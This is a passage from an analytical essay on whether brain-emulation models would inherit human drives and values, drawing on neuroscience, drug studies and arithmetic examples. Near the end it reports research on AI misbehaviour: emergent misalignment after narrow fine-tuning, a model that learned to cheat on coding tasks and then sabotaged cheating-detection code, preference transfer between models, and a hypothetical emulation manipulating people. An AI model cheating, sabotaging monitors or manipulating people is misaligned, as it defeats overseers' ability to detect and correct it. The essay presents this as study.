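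The best new evidence comes from atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons by the genes they use. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) point out that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons of relatively few types, repeated with small variations. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain far fewer neurons but many more types. Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's division between a general-purpose learner, which can grow by adding copies of the same parts, and a system of innate drives and reflexes, which needs separate hardware for each job.

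This support is weaker than it looks, because Chen and Macosko took the idea from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing. Their cell counts are independent data, but their endorsement is not independent. The counts also have a simpler explanation. Swallowing alone requires precise timing of dozens of muscles, and any region that runs hundreds of such routines would need many kinds of cell, whether or not it also trained the cortex's motivations. Asterisk's essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

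The worry about recordings, however, depends on only one part of the theory, the claim that deep structures supply much of an adult's motivation, and the evidence for that is good. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or a desperate need for air. Stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has made human patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. Asterisk's essay adds that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company.

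Evolutionary psychologists can accept all of this. If they are right that the cortex also has innate content, some of a person's drives may be in areas that recordings already cover, which would support the inheritance view.

### What the instruments miss

The human hypothalamus occupies about 4 cubic centimetres, roughly 0.3% of the brain. An fMRI scan with 2.5-millimetre cubic voxels divides it into about 250 voxels. Neurons that promote eating lie next to neurons that suppress it, so a single voxel blends the two. The brainstem is harder to image because it moves with every heartbeat. Its main source of noradrenaline, a neuromodulator involved in alertness, is a pair of thin strips of cells, one on each side, each only about two millimetres wide.

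Even when a scan includes these regions, training gives them little weight. Suppose engineers train a model on 30,000 voxels from the cortex and 250 from the hypothalamus, and count every voxel equally. The hypothalamus then accounts for less than 1% of the error, so predicting it badly barely raises the total. Engineers could give those voxels more weight, but that would also give more weight to noise.

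Electrodes inside the skull avoid the blurring, but surgeons place them to find the source of epileptic seizures, so the electrodes are seldom near the hypothalamus. In one of the few exceptions, Talakoub and colleagues (2017) recorded from the hypothalamus of a patient with Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes relentless hunger. The sight of food increased fast rhythms in the recording when the patient was hungry, while slower rhythms dominated when the patient was full.

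The team then stimulated the hypothalamus at the slower rhythm before and during meals. The patient felt full sooner but still craved food. One patient with a disordered appetite is weak evidence, but the result suggests that an electrode can read a drive's state from the hypothalamus, and that reproducing one feature of that state doesn't reproduce all of it.

Animal data are much better. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of a dozen laboratories, published the mouse recordings that *BrainWideBench* draws on, which cover more than 600,000 neurons, including many in deep regions. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to reward were widespread, which suggests that traces of motivation may be found outside the hypothalamus. But every mouse turned a wheel for the same kind of reward, so the recordings contain very little about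 fear, loneliness or care for pups.

Neuromodulators are also hard to record because electrodes measure voltage. A rise in dopamine or oxytocin has no voltage of its own, so it registers only through changes in how neurons fire, and those changes could have other causes. In animals, researchers can track these chemicals by adding proteins that glow when one of them binds. In people, the methods are mostly slow or invasive. In a 2016 study, Kenneth Kishida, Read Montague and colleagues used a probe in the striatum to measure rapid changes in dopamine in 17 patients playing an investment game. They could do so only because the patients were already having brain surgery for Parkinson's disease.

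### Signals that bypass synapses

Many of these chemicals also travel outside synapses. Neurons release them into the surrounding fluid, where they act on any nearby cell with the right receptor. Researchers know most about this in the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons they have mapped completely.

According to a summary of Barry Bentley's talk in the report of the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. The summary cites no study for this, and the figure is hard to believe. In a wiring diagram that Lav Varshney and colleagues published in 2011, chemical synapses account for about 2,200 of the 77,562 possible one-way links between 279 neurons, or nearly 3%. If wiring had nothing to do with activity, synapses would still connect at least that share of correlated pairs by chance. A true figure of 1% would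 mean that connected neurons were less likely than others to be active together.

Direct measurements, by contrast, show that wiring matters. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and measured how the others responded. Of the 23,433 pairs they tested, 1,310 (6%) passed a strict test for a functional link. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass than the others. The experiment measured responses to stimulation, not correlations, so it doesn't give a corrected version of the 1% figure.

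It also shows that the wiring diagram leaves a lot out. A model built from it predicted the size of the responses very poorly. The researchers then repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't release many of the chemicals that act outside synapses. They found that 53 pairs of neurons had a functional link in normal worms but not in the mutants, about 4% of all the links they found. They consider this a lower bound, because many pairs probably communicate both through synapses and outside them. Some of the signals outside synapses arrived in under a second.

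Bentley may have been thinking of his own earlier work, *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016), which identified the neurons that make dopamine, serotonin and two related chemicals, and the neurons that have receptors for them. Of the 1,940 possible links, 1,860 (96%) join neurons with no synapse or other direct junction between them. These links are inferred from gene activity, which shows that a neuron could receive a chemical but not that it does. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps a dense network of possible links through another class of chemicals in a similar way. By contrast, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports experiments in which the worm's most highly connected neurons strongly influenced correlations across its whole brain.

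Signalling outside synapses is a bigger problem for structural emulation than for models trained on recordings, because a scan of the wiring misses it, while a recording picks up its effects on neurons whatever route the chemical took. Randi and colleagues found that their measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Andrew Leifer, who led the work, told The Transmitter that much of the information "that isn't in the wiring" still matters for predicting neural signals.

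That advantage has limits. The measurements came from stimulating neurons as well as observing them. The researchers also caution that a chemical can't spread as easily through a mammal's brain as through a worm. And a recording can reveal a chemical's effect only if the chemical's level changes during the recording.

### A hunger that never changes

A simple example shows what happens when a drive stays constant. Let x(t) be some recorded brain activity and h a person's hunger, which nobody records:

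x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5h

Suppose the volunteer always comes to the laboratory after the same breakfast, so h is always 1. A network trained on the recordings can learn the rule

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5

and predict every reading perfectly. The rule contains no hunger, only a constant. Both the person and the model settle at the value where x = 0.9x + 0.5, which is 5.

One day the volunteer skips several meals and h rises to 3. The volunteer's activity now settles at 15, the solution to x = 0.9x + 1.5, while the model's activity stays at 5.

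Researchers usually score a model by giving it each real reading and asking it to predict the next one. This would make the failure look small, because the model would be wrong by only 1 each time (0.5 × 3 instead of 0.5 × 1). When the model runs on its own predictions, these errors accumulate until it is off by 10.

The model could have learned a better rule from the same data. Subtracting each step from the next cancels the hunger term, as long as hunger isn't changing, and leaves

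x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.9[x(t) − x(t−1)].

This rule uses two past readings and works for any constant level of hunger. Starting from two readings taken just after h rose to 3 (5, then 6), it would predict 6.9 and 7.71 and eventually settle at 15. Similarly, under Takens's theorem, a short history reveals a variable that nobody measured. But both rules fit the original recordings perfectly, so training on those recordings wouldn't favor the better one. If the volunteer had come in hungry on some days and full on others, only the second rule would have fit.

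Even the better rule estimates the person's hunger from its starting history and then keeps it at that level indefinitely, whereas a person who doesn't eat gets hungrier. To learn that hunger grows, a model would need recordings that continue through missed meals. If it controlled a body, it would also need some signal of when the body had last eaten.

### Rats that had never needed salt

Real drives can be harder to infer than this, as Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed in a 2013 experiment on rats. After a metal lever appeared in the cage, they squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rats' mouths. The rats found this disgusting and soon learned to avoid the lever.

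The researchers then used drugs to make the rats lose sodium, which had never happened to them before. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and gnawed at it. They had not yet tasted salt in this condition, so they couldn't have learned that it was now pleasant. After the sodium loss, the researchers found increased activity in several deep brain regions involved in motivation and in part of the frontal cortex.

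The rats had learned that the lever predicted salt, but whether they wanted salt depended on the state of their bodies, through innate machinery that their earlier behaviour had not revealed. A complete record of their behaviour up to the injection would have shown them avoiding the lever every time, so a model trained on it would have had no evidence that they would later seek the lever out. Detailed recordings of the right neurons might have contained some clue, but nobody knows.

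People also feel some drives for the first time in adulthood. Someone might take part in years of recordings before having a child, and then find that a baby's cry affects them in a way nothing had before. Learning and changed circumstances would explain part of this, and hormones probably another part. A model trained on the earlier recordings would have to learn the reaction from another source, such as data from other parents.

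The salt experiment is a limited guide to human values. Sodium is essential to life, and salt appetite is one of the most rigid drives animals have. It also stays dormant until an emergency, which is the worst case for a model trained on recordings, whereas most people feel hunger, embarrassment and affection nearly every day.

### Traces in the rest of the brain

Defenders of inheritance can therefore reply that common drives leave traces all over the brain. The best evidence is a 2019 study of thirst by William Allen, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues, who recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions while thirsty mice worked for water and gradually drank their fill. Activity across the whole brain differed between thirsty and satisfied mice, and this difference determined how the brain responded to a smell that signalled water. When the researchers activated a small group of thirst-sensing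 neurons in mice that had drunk enough, activity across the brain returned to the thirsty pattern.

So a model could plausibly tell that a mouse is thirsty without any recording from the neurons that sense thirst. For bodily needs, this is a strong reply to the objection that recordings miss those neurons. But the data must include variation, because the researchers could recognise the thirsty pattern only by comparing it with the satisfied one.

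Researchers can create some of this variation in people. In 2020 Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues had 40 volunteers fast for ten hours on one day and spend ten hours alone on another. After fasting, a region of the midbrain responded more strongly to pictures of food. After isolation, it responded more strongly to pictures of people enjoying each other's company. The two patterns of response were similar. A programme to record people for emulation could routinely record volunteers who were hungry, tired, lonely or newly in love.

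Researchers can make volunteers hungry by having them skip a meal, but they can't ethically put them through deep grief, terror or the temptation to betray someone who depends on them. Even pooled recordings would therefore have the least data on the drives that matter most to trustworthiness, such as guilt and loyalty.

The mouse study also doesn't show that a model could produce thirst on its own. When a model predicts a living person, that person's body causes the changes in thirst, but a model running alone has to generate them itself.

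### Adding the drives by hand

Engineers could instead build the drives separately and connect them to the trained model. Hunger looks easy to build, because they could write a variable that rises with time since the last meal and falls when the simulated body eats.

In the hunger example, though, they would also have to know how strongly hunger affects brain activity. Write the trained model as

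x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + a + ch,

where h is the new hunger variable, c is the strength of its effect and a is everything else. Recordings made when h was always 1 show only that a + c = 0.5. If c is 0.5, the model settles at 15 when h reaches 3. If c is 0.1, it settles at 7. The data fit both equally well, so engineers who add a drive by hand still need recordings in which the drive varied.

Social drives are far harder to specify. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest that human values may have three sources: reward systems that all mammals share, including care, fear, play and grief; uniquely human versions of these, such as gift giving and belonging to a group; and the products of thought and culture. They hope such a list could help an AI learn what people value from fewer examples. That use is sensible, but the list is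 far from a specification, since nobody knows how to write "care" as a formula.

Birdsong shows how complicated even a narrow drive can be. As Asterisk's essay explains, a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memory than expected, but the same circuits mute this error signal when the bird sings to a potential mate. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory, a comparison and the social situation, so an engineer who simply rewarded "good singing" would not reproduce the bird's drive.

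Researchers could also copy the drives from the brain's structure. The hypothalamus is small, so scanning a person's hypothalamus and brainstem would take far less work than scanning the whole brain, and a model trained on recordings could stand in for the cortex. This hybrid deserves more attention. But the worm experiments show that a wiring map leaves uncertain how strong many connections are, and even whether they excite or inhibit, and that it misses signals outside synapses. Chen and Macosko expect that researchers will have to characterise the steering system's cells one type at a time, because it lacks the repeating design that makes the cortex easier to study.

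Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out which brain circuits produce human social instincts before anyone builds an AI that learns the way the cortex does. His reason is that an AI with a powerful learning system would pursue something even if nobody knew how to make it care about people. Engineers would also need to understand these circuits to add social drives to a model trained on brain recordings.

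### Values an adult has already learned

The third reply is that adults no longer need the drives much. A child may learn not to lie because lying makes a parent angry and feels horrible. By forty, honesty may have become a habit and part of how the person sees themselves. If the learning system now stores it, recordings of the cortex might capture it, and a model could inherit the value without the drives that helped to form it.

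This has some merit. Sarma and colleagues' third source, the products of thought and culture, is very unlikely to be located in the hypothalamus. Nobody is born with a drive to respect copyright or keep kosher, and people keep commitments even when they no longer feel much about them.

But there is also evidence that learned wants keep depending on the deeper systems. The rats' learned dislike of the lever reversed within one session when their bodies changed. In people, Chen and Macosko note, drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 have shown success in treating addiction. A craving for alcohol takes years to learn, yet a drug that acts on receptors in both of Byrnes's systems can weaken it. But patients taking such drugs don't usually seem to lose their principles or stop loving their children. Appetites seem to depend closely on the current state of the body, while at least some commitments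 depend on it less.

Neither example is evidence about honesty. For that, researchers would have to learn whether people keep their moral commitments when the drives behind them weaken. The loss of sympathy in frontotemporal dementia suggests they may not, but the disease destroys cortex, so it doesn't cleanly separate the loss of drives from the loss of learned values.

### Knowing what people value without caring

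A model that captured everything except the drives could identify what people find cruel or generous, and predict what its donor would say about either. Byrnes compares an AI without social instincts to high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but feel little motivation to act on the answers. They can also plan, learn and succeed at difficult work, which is his main reason for thinking that general intelligence doesn't require social instincts.

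The comparison is useful but incomplete, because sociopaths still have plenty of drives. Removing every drive might produce something closer to a rare condition that follows damage to parts of the striatum or the nearby pallidum. Some patients with this condition sit for hours doing nothing and report having no thoughts, yet can answer questions and carry out tasks when someone prompts them. A model in this state would know a great deal but wouldn't start anything on its own.

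A model that only predicted its donor would still act, because it would generate the donor's next action whether or not anything in it worked like a desire. It would look after a friend because the donor would have. This would last as long as its predictions were good, but a missing drive could make them wrong without warning, as in the hunger example.

An embodied twin is more worrying, because the engineers' rewards would replace the missing drives. The system would know human feelings in detail but have goals that did not come from them. It could use that knowledge to pursue its goals by manipulating people, as a con artist does.

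Knowledge of human values would still be useful, because a model can't follow an instruction to treat people fairly unless it has learned what people consider fair. But language models already get much of this knowledge from text. If brain recordings add only knowledge, the reason to trust the model would have to come from how engineers trained it afterwards.

### Recordings and tests that would settle it

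The salt experiment would be a good test of emulator theory. Researchers could record rats' brains and behaviour in detail, train several versions of a model on the recordings, and have each version predict what the rats will do when the lever appears after their first loss of sodium.

| The model's training data | If the model predicts that the rats will seek the lever |
|---|---|
| Rats that never lacked anything | Ordinary recordings contain dormant drives, which would be strong support for inheritance |
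| The same rats, recorded at varying levels of hunger and thirst | A model can generalise from some drives to others |
| Those recordings, plus other rats that had lost sodium but never seen the lever | A model can combine one animal's knowledge with a drive it has learned from others |
| Any of these, with the hypothalamus and brainstem included | Compared with the version without them, shows how much the deep structures add |

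Success only in the third row would still be encouraging, because it would mean that pooled data can supply a drive that an individual has never felt. Failure in that row despite plenty of data would count against the inheritance view.

The comparison in the last row is just as important, and researchers could start it with existing mouse recordings. They could train one model on the cortex alone and another on the cortex and hypothalamus, then compare their predictions for animals in an unfamiliar state. If the two did equally well, the cortex would contain enough traces of the drives, and the shortage of deep human recordings would matter much less.

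Besides testing predictions, engineers should test the model running by itself. They would put a trained virtual mouse in an environment without food for two simulated days. If it has inherited hunger, it should search more and take greater risks as time passes, and should stop soon after it eats. Engineers would have to leave out any reward for finding food, because that reward could produce the same behavior.

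The most useful human recordings would come from patients who already have electrodes in or near the hypothalamus for medical reasons, with the cortex recorded at the same time over many days of ordinary life. Even a few such patients would show how well cortical activity reflects the state of the deeper structures. Recording healthy volunteers before and after fasting or isolation would extend this work beyond patients. Researchers won't be able to tell whether a recording misses the circuits that produce guilt, loyalty and restraint until they find out which circuits those are.

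## Whether values would hold under further learning and in new conditions

Even a model that perfectly captured a person's drives and values as of the last day of recording would have to keep them as it encountered new people and events. If engineers froze its connections, it could learn very little from these experiences. If they let the connections change, they would need the person's update rules, the processes by which a brain changes its connections with experience, and recordings reveal very little about those rules.

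### Life without learning

Most brain simulations so far are frozen emulations, which run without their connections ever changing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives the example of BAAIWorm, a model of the roundworm *C. elegans* that reproduces the animal's basic movements but can't learn. According to the essay, a frozen emulation should behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not for longer.

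People with amnesia give some reason to think that character could last longer than that. In 1953 surgeons treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He formed almost no new memories of events for the remaining 55 years of his life, yet researchers who worked with him for decades found him consistently good-natured. He could still learn skills, though. He learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he never remembered practising.

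Benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, temporarily cause the same condition. Kaplan and Hunsberger (2023), in *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia*, review how these drugs stop people forming new memories. *What is the level of evidence for the amnestic effects of sedatives*, a meta-analysis of trials in children, found this kind of amnesia in 223 of 418 children who took a benzodiazepine (53%) and 50 of 328 who took a placebo (15%). A sedated patient may talk to the doctor and later remember none of it, so a mind can keep responding for a while after much of its learning has stopped.

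A frozen model trained on brain recordings would also have a substitute for memory, because it predicts each moment from a stretch of recent history. It could adjust to anything in that stretch, but not to anything older, just as Centaur adjusts to earlier choices in a transcript although its connections stay fixed. Some language models can process about a million tokens (word-pieces) at once. If a brain model used 100 tokens for each tenth of a second, a million would cover about 17 minutes. With one token per tenth of a second, they would cover about 28 hours.

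Freezing the model therefore suits short jobs. Engineers could restart it every morning from the same saved state, so nothing would carry over and its values would be the same every day. But the model could never make a lasting friend or learn from hurting someone, and after a few years it would resemble the person only as they used to be.

### Where the learning rules would come from

A brain changes on several timescales at once, and a week of recording covers the fast changes far better than the slow ones.

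| What changes | Timescale | Separate stretches of that length in a week |
|---|---|---|
| How a neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds | About 600 million (1 millisecond each) |
| Temporary strengthening or weakening of synapses | Fractions of a second to seconds | About 600,000 (1 second each) |
| Lasting strengthening or weakening of synapses | Minutes to hours | 168 (1 hour each) |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | 7 (1 day each) |

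Changes in character are slower still. In 2006 Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 92 samples of people whom researchers had followed over time, and found that people tend to become more conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between the ages of 20 and 40. Suppose someone's conscientiousness rises by half a standard deviation over ten years, or 0.05 a year. Researchers measure it daily, but good and bad days throw each reading off by about σ = 0.3. After T days, the uncertainty in their estimate of the daily trend is roughly

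σ√12 / T^1.5.

After two weeks, the error in the estimated trend is about 7 standard deviations a year, more than a hundred times the real trend. After two years, it is about 0.02 standard deviations a year, small enough for researchers to detect the change. Even then, they would know only that the person had changed. To learn the person's update rules, they would also have to find out which experiences caused the change.

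The essay expresses strong doubt that anyone could infer update rules from coarse brain measurements, because these average over thousands to millions of neurons and many different rules could produce the same average. Researchers could instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and examine them afterwards. The essay, with help from an AI model, roughly puts the cost of a million such measurements at $100 million and of a hundred million at $5–10 billion. No one has yet tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

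Without those rules, engineers would probably let the model go on learning by gradient descent, which had fitted it to the recordings by adjusting its connections step by step to lower the prediction error L. Once the model was running on its own, there would be no recording of what the person would have done next, so the engineers would have to choose a new objective to replace L. They might train the model to predict its own sensations or to do well at its job, and this choice would shape what it became. Machine-learned components that fill gaps in an emulation raise the same worry, but a learning process unlike the brain's would go on changing the model for as long as it ran.

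Gradient descent also alters any connection that lowers the current error, even if an old habit or scruple depended on that connection. Engineers call the result catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to penalise changes to the connections that mattered most in the original training:

L(θ) + (μ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of connection i when the original training ended, Fᵢ estimates how much the model's predictions depended on it, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a good safeguard against new learning erasing everything the model inherited. But Fᵢ is close to zero for a connection that matters only in situations the recordings don't cover, so the penalty leaves such connections free to change. They might include the connections that govern how the model behaves under serious temptation.

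The better solution would be to train a model on recordings of many people over several years to predict how they change. The model would then learn at least an approximate human update rule. No one has such recordings from healthy people.

### How much drugs, genes and sleep change people

The essay argues that a brain's moment-to-moment processing is robust but its update rules are delicate. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, whereas the essay cites antidepressants, benzodiazepines, a common gene variant and sleep loss as evidence that the update rules are easily disturbed. It suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would be like someone who had taken a drug for years, recognisably the same person but with altered learning, emotions and personality. The research only partly supports this argument.

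The antidepressants in question are SSRIs, which raise serotonin levels by slowing its removal from synapses. The best evidence that they affect a moral value comes from Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either a single dose of the SSRI citalopram or a placebo. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. Leaving out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the researchers modelled the appeal of switching to the other option as

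ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where Δm is the extra money, Δs the extra shocks and κ the person's aversion to causing harm. Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for more money. Citalopram raised the average price that volunteers put on a shock to the stranger from 44p to 73p, and on a shock to themselves from 35p to 60p. It did not change how much pain they could bear. In a second experiment, with 86 volunteers, a drug that raises dopamine reduced people's tendency to spare the stranger more than themselves, though this effect was weaker.

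A single dose changes the brain's present state, however, and reveals nothing about its update rules. For those, the more direct test is Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*. They gave 64 healthy volunteers either an SSRI or a placebo for an average of 26 days, then had them learn which pictures tended to win or lose money. A standard model of such learning is

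V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is the value a person expects from a picture, r is what they actually get, and α is the learning rate. The SSRI group learned more slowly from losses, by about 0.15 on the scale of α. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.01 to 0.31, so the result would not pass the stricter 95% test. The two groups chose correctly about equally often.

Earlier results on SSRIs and learning conflict. Langley and colleagues cite one study that found a week on an SSRI improved learning from punishment and worsened learning from reward, and another that found two weeks improved both. An earlier paper on Langley and colleagues' own trial, *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023), used a different task and found unchanged learning rates but a weaker response to reward and punishment.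 SSRIs probably affect learning, but the direction of the effect is still unclear.

If the 0.15 difference is real, it would matter most for rare events. With learning rates of 0.35 and 0.20, a starting V of 0 and r = −1, ten punishments bring V to −0.99 for the faster learner and −0.89 for the slower one. After one punishment, the values are −0.35 and −0.20. Two minds with different learning rates could therefore learn similar values for frequent events but very different ones for a rare event, such as a single betrayal.

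Evidence on personality is mixed too. In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), patients taking the SSRI paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* also reports that patients became less neurotic, disagreeable and impulsive on an SSRI, but it compares two treatments, so it can't separate the drug's effect from the effect of recovery. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (2012), Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues gave 80 healthy people with a depressed parent or sibling an SSRI or a placebo for four weeks and found no significant effect on neuroticism. Agreeableness rose slightly on the drug, but the increase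 was not significant after correcting for testing many traits. The SSRI may mainly change people who are depressed, or the dose may have been too low and the treatment too short to show an effect.

Benzodiazepines can alter moral choices as well as block new memories. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) tested 41 volunteers once on a small dose of lorazepam and once on a placebo. The volunteers read dilemmas in which they could harm one person directly to save several others. They approved of doing so 40.3% of the time on the drug and 33.6% on the placebo. When the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch, they approved 48.3% of the time on the drug and 63.9% on the placebo, though this difference was not statistically significant. These results don't show that the drug simply makes people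 more ruthless.

The claim about genes is the weakest. COMT is an enzyme that helps clear dopamine from the front of the brain, and a common variant of its gene changes one amino acid. The essay says this variant measurably affects cognitive style, but *Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive Effects of the Catechol-O-Methyltransferase Gene* (2008) concluded that it has little if any association with cognitive function. *Neural substrates of pleiotropic action of genetic variation in COMT* (2010), which pooled brain-imaging studies, found a large difference in prefrontal activity (0.73 standard deviations). If both are right, two people can have similar cognitive ability even when their brain scans differ noticeably. This is mildly encouraging for emulation because it suggests that some errors in matching brain activity would be harmless.

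Sleep loss has a clearer effect on how people treat each other. In *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022) kept volunteers awake for a night, and their average score on a questionnaire about wanting to help others fell from 3.88 to 3.59. Of the 23 people analysed, 78% became less willing to help. The researchers also examined more than 3 million charitable donations in the United States. The amounts fell by about 10% in the week after the clocks went forward, but not in Arizona and Hawaii, which don't change their clocks. The researchers attribute the fall to the lost hour of sleep, but in their separate study of 136 people, helpfulness was predicted by sleep quality and not by sleep length.

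Most of these effects are modest, temporary changes of mood or state. No study found that a drug or a sleepless night made decent people cruel. This weakens the claim that human values are sensitive to the exact update rules. But in every case the drug or the lack of sleep acted on a living brain whose other controls still worked. Gradient descent would be a much bigger departure from human learning than any SSRI, and the essay raises the possibility that wrong rules could push an emulation into states that no living brain can enter.

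### Thirty seconds and an hour

The forum author who argues that partial progress on emulation would do harm describes a possible scenario in which engineers build something that is just like a human on the scale of 30 seconds. As it learns, using algorithms the engineers chose because they work as well as human ones, it slowly becomes a more alien kind of intelligence. Anyone who tested it in short conversations would find nothing wrong.

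Even without learning, small errors add up. Suppose that in each step of 100 milliseconds, a model has a 0.1% chance of departing from what the person would have done, and that it never returns. The probability that it still agrees after n steps is

0.999ⁿ.

If the model takes 10 steps per second and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing at each step, the probability that it has not yet departed is 0.74 after thirty seconds, 0.05 after five minutes, and about 2 in 10 quadrillion after an hour. To have an even chance of lasting a year, it could depart only about once in 455 million steps.

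The assumption that the model never returns does most of the work here. If a model that has departed has a 1% chance of returning at each step, it comes back after ten seconds on average. The share of time it spends away from the person's path then settles at

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%,

and stays there indefinitely. So the important question is whether anything pulls the model back. Hunger, sleep, habits and the reactions of friends all do this for people. A model that ran without a body or company would lack some of these influences, and one whose connections changed by a foreign rule might gradually lose the others.

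### Weather, climate and rare choices

Defenders of emulation can reasonably reply to this arithmetic that a model shouldn't be expected to follow a person's exact path. Noise in the brain would send even the same person down a slightly different path if they started again from the same moment. Mineault and colleagues compare the task to modeling the climate rather than predicting the weather. For a person, the climate is a set of dispositions, meaning how likely they are to do various things in various situations. A model passes if its dispositions stay within the range that the person's own would have.

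This standard is much fairer than exact agreement, and researchers could check it quickly for common behaviour. For example, someone who interrupts people five times a day provides plenty of data on interrupting within a month.

The model is harder to compare with a person on rare choices. Suppose someone has a real opportunity to betray a friend for a large reward once a year, and resists it every year for ten years. If p is the chance of giving in each time, the largest p consistent with this record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26. Ten years of loyalty are therefore compatible with about a one-in-four chance of giving in each time. Engineers could measure the model's rate precisely by giving it a thousand simulated opportunities, but they would have no accurate human rate to compare it with.

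Averages also hide rare failures. A model could match a person on 9,999 choices out of 10,000 and differ on the one that mattered. Defenders of the climate argument need evidence that the model's rare choices stay in range as well as its common ones.

A climate model tuned to past averages may get it wrong when the climate changes, for example as carbon dioxide builds up. A person's dispositions also change with new experience, and the unusual circumstances in which a copy would live would change them too. A model could reproduce all of a person's present dispositions and still respond to its first year in those circumstances differently from how the person would.

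### What further training does to language models

Nobody has trained a brain model long enough to see its values shift, but researchers have seen this happen in language models. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. None of the examples were about ethics. The fine-tuned model gave malicious or power-seeking answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did, and the researchers called this "emergent misalignment". The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance.

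Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect at rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice and other narrow datasets. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, in 12% of trials it also tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating.

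These models seem to have inferred from the examples what kind of character they were supposed to be. For example, suppose a network gives 99% weight to playing an honest assistant and 1% to playing a malicious one, and that a malicious assistant is three times as likely to write a given piece of faulty code. Each example then triples the odds of the malicious character. After five examples, the odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, which gives the malicious character 71% of the weight.

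Two experimental results fit this account. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, as expected if either character would be equally likely to write the code when asked for that reason. When the Anthropic researchers told their model during training that cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, although the model kept cheating.

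If engineers trained a model on pooled brain recordings from thousands of people, it would learn to continue the brain activity of both kind and spiteful people. Narrow further training could then change the balance between them. People may change in a similar way, though to a lesser degree. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people partly infer their own attitudes by observing what they do. But a person has only one history, and often feels bad after acting against it.

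The comparison has limits. The researchers gave their models thousands of examples that all showed the same kind of behaviour, whereas ordinary life is varied. Researchers at OpenAI also restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, so the shift can be easy to reverse. And if a network had learned one person's dispositions from years of recordings, those dispositions might be more stable than a character that a chatbot acquired late in training. Still, these experiments undermine the idea that a network's values will stay the same while it learns an unrelated skill.

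Copies of one emulation could also influence each other. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. They instructed one model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same original network. Copies of one emulation would meet that condition, so a change in one might spread to any that learned from its work.

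### Selection among copies

Values can shift across a population even if no individual changes. Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford discussed this in a talk on value drift at the 2024 Berkeley workshop. According to Rao's report, she argued that a successful emulation should start with the same values as a biological human, so no one would have to specify them. She then used evolutionary theory to ask how those values might change, treating emulations as replicators, which copy themselves and so undergo natural selection.

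Suppose that 1% of the copies in use are a little more ruthless than the rest, and that customers therefore copy them 10% more each month. The ratio of ruthless copies to others starts at 1:99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 a month. It reaches 1:1 after

ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 months.

Within about four years, most copies would be ruthless. Freezing the copies would not prevent this, because the change comes from which copies people choose to run.

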